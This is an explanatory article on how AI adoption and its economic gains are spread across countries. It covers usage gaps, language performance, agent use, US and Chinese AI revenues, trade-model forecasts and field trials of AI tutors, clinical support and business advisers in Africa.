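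Free chatbots may be enough for homework or a letter to a landlord. They help less with long tasks that need a lot of compute, because developers usually limit that compute or charge for it. So the price of the best AI could remain a barrier in poor countries even if basic AI stays free.

### Language

South Korea is Microsoft's main example of how AI models can attract users by getting better at a language. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. As these models came out, South Korea rose from 25th to 12th in the world for AI use.

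Two other things changed around the same time. In April 2025, ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli became a craze in South Korea and brought in millions of first-time users. The government set up a national AI committee in September, a month after GPT-5's release. Microsoft credits all three, but it's impossible to tell from its figures how much each contributed.

Japan had a similar rise without such an obvious craze. The share of people there who use AI grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

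These two cases make it likely that people use AI more when it works well in their language, but other factors matter too. AI has always worked best in English, yet Americans use it less than the French or Koreans do. Korean and Japanese also have a great deal of text to train on. Microsoft hopes that speakers of less well-represented languages will use AI more as models improve, but improving models in those languages is harder because developers have less text and fewer paying customers.

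### Use by companies

About 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank. The US rate is 1.9 times India's, and people in the Global North use AI at about 1.8 times the rate of people in the Global South. The gap is wider for advanced uses.

The 23 percent figure for India leaves out informal businesses, which employ most of the country's workers. A street vendor or a family workshop may use a chatbot on a phone, but probably has no software that AI could connect to. If AI use is lower in these businesses, the share of all Indian firms that use AI is well below 23 percent.

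Even a registered company needs more than access to AI to make good use of it. If its invoices are on paper, an employee can ask a chatbot how to write a payment reminder, but the AI can't find out which customers are late in paying. Someone has to put the records into a database, decide what the AI may do and check its work. The World Bank lists well-organized data, digital skills and effective management among the things firms need, and expects that without them "access will spread faster than meaningful adoption". Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern in earlier technologies.

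Companies in poor countries may get some of this help from abroad. The World Bank reports that South Asian industries with the most potential to use AI are attracting more international partnerships. A foreign partner can bring software, experienced managers and customers, though mostly to companies that already do business internationally.

### From occasional chats to agents

Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts the same in Microsoft's data as a programmer who runs agents all day. That difference in use matters more as agents take on more work. In May 2025, AI agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. By March 2026 the monthly number was 2.3 million, 28 times as many. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who use AI grew by only about 18 percent.

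If heavy users are mostly in rich countries, user counts will increasingly understate how concentrated AI use is. Suppose that one in ten AI users in the North runs agents that do 100 times as much work as a chatbot does for an ordinary user, but only one in 50 users in the South does. With the user shares from the second quarter of 2026, AI would do about 6.5 times as much work per working-age person in the North as in the South, although the North would have only 1.8 times as many users per person.

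Nobody publishes good figures on agents for every country, so the true ratio is unknown. The web-traffic data cover only chatbot visits and leave out companies that connect their own software to a model through an API. In Anthropic's sample, users handed Claude a task with little human involvement in 77 percent of API conversations, compared with about half of conversations on its consumer website.

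People also use Claude differently across countries. Programming is the most common use everywhere, but it makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. People in richer countries use Claude for a wider range of work, including teaching, office administration and science. In countries with less use per person, people are also more likely to hand Claude whole tasks than to work through them with it. This may be because the first people to adopt AI in any country are programmers and others comfortable with automation. A few very active programmers in Bengaluru can add a lot to India's total use even if most Indian offices haven't adopted AI.

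Some people in poor countries benefit from AI without appearing in any of these figures. The World Bank promotes "small AI", low-cost tools for a particular job that can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. For example, a farmer who has never opened a chatbot might get an AI-generated weather forecast by text message. Microsoft doesn't count him as an AI user, but the forecast can still help him decide when to plant. Adapting such tools to local crops and languages is much cheaper than building a frontier model, but it still takes skilled people and local data.

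## Which countries gain income from AI

AI raises incomes in at least four ways, which favor different countries. When an AI forecast helps a farmer plant at the right time, the farmer earns more, and so do the company that built the model and that company's chip supplier.

### Four kinds of gain

| Gain | Who receives it | Where most of it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of AI and chip companies | Shareholders | The United States, with some in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China |
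| Wages in the industry | Researchers, engineers, data center builders | AI clusters, and places where companies build data centers |
| Higher productivity of firms that use AI | Their owners, workers and customers | Countries whose firms adopt AI, and the countries they sell to |
| Value to users beyond what they pay | Anyone who uses AI | Roughly where the users live |

Suppose an accounting firm in Nairobi pays $1,000 a year for AI that saves it $5,000 worth of work. The $1,000 goes abroad, and more than half of it may pay for computing. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

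The other $4,000 stays in Nairobi at first, as profit for the accounting firm. Once its competitors use AI too, they will probably cut their fees, and the gain will pass to their clients. Kenya still keeps the gain if those clients are Kenyan, but much of it goes to Britain if they are in London.

GDP mostly leaves out the value that users get beyond what they pay. The Information reported, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid for it in 2025, and that OpenAI spent $3.9 billion on answers for the rest, or less than $5 per person. A student in Lagos who gets free help with algebra may value it at far more, but that benefit doesn't raise Nigeria's GDP.

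### How much of the value developers keep

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of it between 1948 and 2001 as profits above a normal return on investment. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent at first, and that competition then reduces those profits by around a fifth each year.

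An early estimate suggests that AI followed this pattern at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion more to American users in 2024 than those users paid. AI companies' revenue from them was about $7 billion. People are bad at pricing things they get for free, so the $97 billion is rough, but the conclusion would change only if it were far too high.

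Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and AI has far fewer suppliers than most industries. Competition between models pushes down the price of using them, because customers can switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. It lowers chip prices less while chips are scarce, because customers bid against one another for the same capacity and the higher prices go to whoever sells the chips. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for its 2025 fiscal year, meaning that about three-quarters of its revenue was left after the direct costs of its products. New chip factories take years to build, so these profits could last longer than a lead in models.

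So far, though, investors have been subsidizing users. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for that year showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. These companies are still profitable, but they are putting almost all their spare cash into data centers. They will need higher revenue to earn it back, so today's prices may not last.

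### AI revenue in the United States and China

OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from AI as China's leading developers combined. The table gives annualized revenue, which extrapolates a recent month or so to a full year. The estimates are from Rhodium Group and Epoch AI, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and by 张. The margins are Rhodium's, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

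| Company | Annualized revenue, mid-2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 to 1 billion | 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to the companies' advertising and shopping businesses. By late November, the American figures had grown to $81 billion in annualized revenue for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

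Chinese companies earn so little partly because their prices are low. Most of their leading models cost $0.04 to $0.50 for a standard task, compared with $1 to $2 for high-end GPT models and $2 to $4 for the top Claude models, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than a million yuan (about $150,000) a day.

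Open weights cost their developers even more revenue. In August 2026, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it too. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88 to 22 percent. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Some of the money goes to American companies that host Chinese models. According to a Reuters report that 张 cites, Moonshot is seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3.

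Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much each country's AI contributes to the world. A company that charges a tenth of the price and earns a tenth of the revenue does just as many tasks. The accounting firm in Nairobi keeps more of the value if it can use a cheap Chinese model, while shareholders in Beijing get very little. Revenue is a better guide to who can pay for the next model. China is investing about $139 billion in AI infrastructure this year, compared with around $800 billion in the United States, and Rhodium Group says that both financing and the shortage of chips limit Chinese spending.

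The American lead in revenue is less secure than its size suggests. About 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses comes from the top 1 percent of their customers, and 虎嗅网 cites reports that companies are switching to cheap open models. Zhipu is also growing quickly, though its 2025 revenue was only $106 million, according to Fortune (2026).

### How trade passes the gains on

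Profits and wages in the AI industry go to few countries, but any country can gain from using AI or from buying goods and services that others made with it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimate how much these gains will add to incomes over ten years. They begin with a multiplication for each industry in each country:

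Productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × rise in the share of firms using AI

The gain per task is set at 30 percent, the average of the most precise experiments. If AI can speed up half the tasks in banking, and the share of banks using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity in banking rises by 6 percent (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06). In the slow scenario, AI spreads at the pace of electricity and can do only what it could in 2023. In the other two scenarios it can do more, and it spreads at the pace of computers and the internet in the medium scenario and of mobile phones in the fast one.

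Filippucci and colleagues then put these gains into a model of trade among 76 countries and 45 industries. In the model, an industry that becomes more productive cuts its prices, which helps its customers at home and abroad but takes business from its competitors. Workers can move between industries but not between countries.

| Countries | Extra growth in income per person, slow to fast scenario |
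|---|---|
| United States, Switzerland, Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 points a year |
| China, India | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 |

In the medium scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in OECD countries. After ten years, average income would be about 1 percent higher in the country that gains least and 10 percent higher in the one that gains most. Rich countries gain more because more of their firms adopt AI and because finance, software and professional services make up more of their economies. Adoption matters more than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, labor productivity in the countries that gain least would grow by an extra 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1.

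Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in Central and Eastern Europe and even more in parts of Latin America. But the model suggests that a country would gain little if it left AI adoption to others. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model again for each country, assuming that it alone did not adopt AI. The median OECD country then gained only 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 percent over a decade. Imports still became cheaper, but the country's own firms lost customers to more productive rivals, which canceled most of the benefit.

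Firms may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. A shop that buys from a warehouse company with AI-run logistics, for example, might adopt a similar system for its own stock. If these knowledge spillovers are strong, they could triple the productivity gains in some Latin American countries, which buy a lot from the United States, and add 30 to 40 percent in several Central and Eastern European ones. They add little elsewhere. The estimates for strong spillovers assume much more learning than earlier studies of innovation found, so the tripling is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

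Some of the country estimates rest on little data. The adoption rates for Latin America come entirely from a statistical model. China and India rank high because Filippucci and colleagues assumed high adoption there. That assumption is generous for India, where most firms don't use AI yet. The paper also leaves out companies that produce AI, so it probably understates the American gain. The 30 percent gain per task comes from experiments in which early tools helped people with their work. AI agents can now do some of that work alone, so the gains could be much larger everywhere, though not necessarily more equal.

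### Three disadvantages that multiply

The OECD and Harvard paper reports results only for OECD and G20 countries, which leaves out almost all of the poorest ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), include them as a group. They start with a gain in productivity for a benchmark country and scale it for every other region:

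Region's gain = benchmark gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could change. That share is up to 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Access covers chips, data centers and data, and the main scenarios assume every region has full access to them.

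Because the formula multiplies these factors, disadvantages compound. A country with half the benchmark's preparedness and half its exposure gets a quarter of its productivity gain. If the country also has half the access, it gets an eighth.

Over a decade, AI raises world GDP by 1.3 percent in the low scenario and nearly 4 percent in the high one. American GDP rises by 1.9 to 5.6 percent. In percentage terms, advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries, with China near the middle. The difference is far larger in dollars. A 5.6 percent gain adds $4,480 to an income of $80,000, while a 2.8 percent gain adds $70 to an income of $2,500.

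Limited access to AI widens the gap between countries. When Cerutti and colleagues halved access in their model for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, AI's effect on growth in the United States became more than three times that in low-income countries. Better preparedness narrowed the gap but did not close it. The real gap could be wider because the model has no foreign ownership, so an American company's profit in Kenya would be counted as Kenyan income.

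Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) are more optimistic, partly because they expect AI to make trading cheaper. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) compared four scenarios that differ in how far less-prepared countries catch up. In the best case in a related paper, *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers and Kalachyhin, 2025), AI adds 13 percent to world GDP and 35 percent to trade over 15 years. The GDP gain is about 0.8 percent a year, twice the rate in the IMF's high scenario.

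The current revenue of AI companies suggests that the IMF's range is too low. World GDP is about $120 trillion, so the IMF's forecast amounts to a gain of $1.6 trillion to $4.8 trillion a year after a decade. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the generative AI market is already approaching $200 billion a year, which is 4 to 13 percent of that gain. If the market tripled, as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did in the first eight months of 2026, it would be 13 to 38 percent. Either AI will add more to world output than the IMF expects, or its suppliers will take a much larger share of the gains than Nordhaus's innovators did. The first seems more likely, because customers would be unlikely to triple their spending on something that returned so little to them.

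### Whether AI removes the advantage of low wages

None of these models allows for what may be the greatest danger to poor countries, that rich countries stop buying their labor. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from trade in the last half century. South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made by low-paid workers, and India and the Philippines have done something similar with services. If machines do the work, low wages no longer attract customers. Production can move to countries with plenty of capital, and workers in poor countries lose jobs and bargaining power. A few companies in rich countries may meanwhile take most of the market.

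The danger to countries that answer calls for foreign companies depends on whether AI replaces their workers or helps them. Suppose a customer's call costs $10 to answer in Ohio, $3 in Manila and 50 cents with AI. An American company that saves $7 a call by hiring in Manila would save $9.50 by using AI. But if AI can't handle the call alone and instead makes every agent twice as fast, the cost falls to $5 in Ohio and $1.50 in Manila. Manila is still much cheaper, and lower prices may bring in new customers.

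The best early evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of about 5,000 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14 percent, and the least experienced agents gained most. But higher productivity can also eliminate jobs. If the number of calls doesn't change, a 14 percent gain means about 12 percent fewer agents can do the same work.

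Outsourcing employment had not collapsed by 2024. The Philippine industry grew from about 1.7 million workers in 2023 to 1.82 million in 2024, according to its trade association. In India, Tata Consultancy Services announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 percent of its staff, though it blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. These figures predate companies' large-scale use of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of what will happen now that AI can handle more work without a person.

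Forecasts for these workers differ. The WTO expects wages to rise overall but service workers, especially in developing countries, to face the greatest disruption, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). Filippucci and colleagues expect India to be among the biggest winners, even though nearly 30 percent of its exports come from the five industries most exposed to AI. But their model holds employment constant and, as they acknowledge, doesn't account for companies possibly bringing customer service back home.

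Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is probably right about standardized services such as simple customer support and data entry, where the customer cares only about the result and the price. It is weaker for work in which someone must take responsibility for mistakes or deal with a client's disorganized records. It also applies less to the poorest countries, which sell few services abroad. AI and robots may instead close off the route to growth before these countries can take it. Cerutti and colleagues cite work by Alonso and others in which robots that replace unskilled workers can lower GDP in developing countries.

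### Whether AI can supply scarce expertise

The World Bank makes the opposite argument in *World Development Report 2026*. Poor countries are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and AI can do part of their work. A clinic without a doctor may therefore gain more from a fairly good AI diagnosis than a hospital full of specialists gains from an excellent one. In this view, AI supplies skills that poor countries lack instead of competing with their plentiful labor.

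The World Bank sees the concentration of AI in a few companies as a risk, because it makes countries dependent on foreign suppliers. But it also sees a saving, because others have already spent billions of dollars on models that a country only has to adapt. The Bank advises most countries to adopt existing tools first and then adapt them to local needs, and it expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting. It puts building frontier models last because that takes the most money and skill.

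However, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity only slowly in countries without reliable infrastructure, good schools and institutions, and data in local languages, all of which poor countries often lack. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, also cites a shortage of finance and notes that poor countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. These concerns partly conflict with the optimistic argument, because a lack of trained people makes AI's advice more valuable but also harder to use.

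Field trials provide some evidence on which effect is stronger. In Sierra Leone, students used a tutor based on Google's Gemini for eight weeks in lessons led by their teachers. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that their math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year of progress and would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained most. Google was testing its own product, and the result doesn't show what the tutor would achieve without a teacher.

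*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a World Bank trial in Nigeria. Six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot raised students' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, and those who started out ahead again gained more. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested an AI system that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that, in a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the system used, helped run the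 study. Penda already had electronic records and trained staff, and it had to coach its clinicians before they used the system well.

Only one of these trials measured income. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their revenue or profits. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. The adviser used GPT-4. Newer models might answer those questions better, but owners would still need the judgment to decide which advice to follow and the money to act on it.
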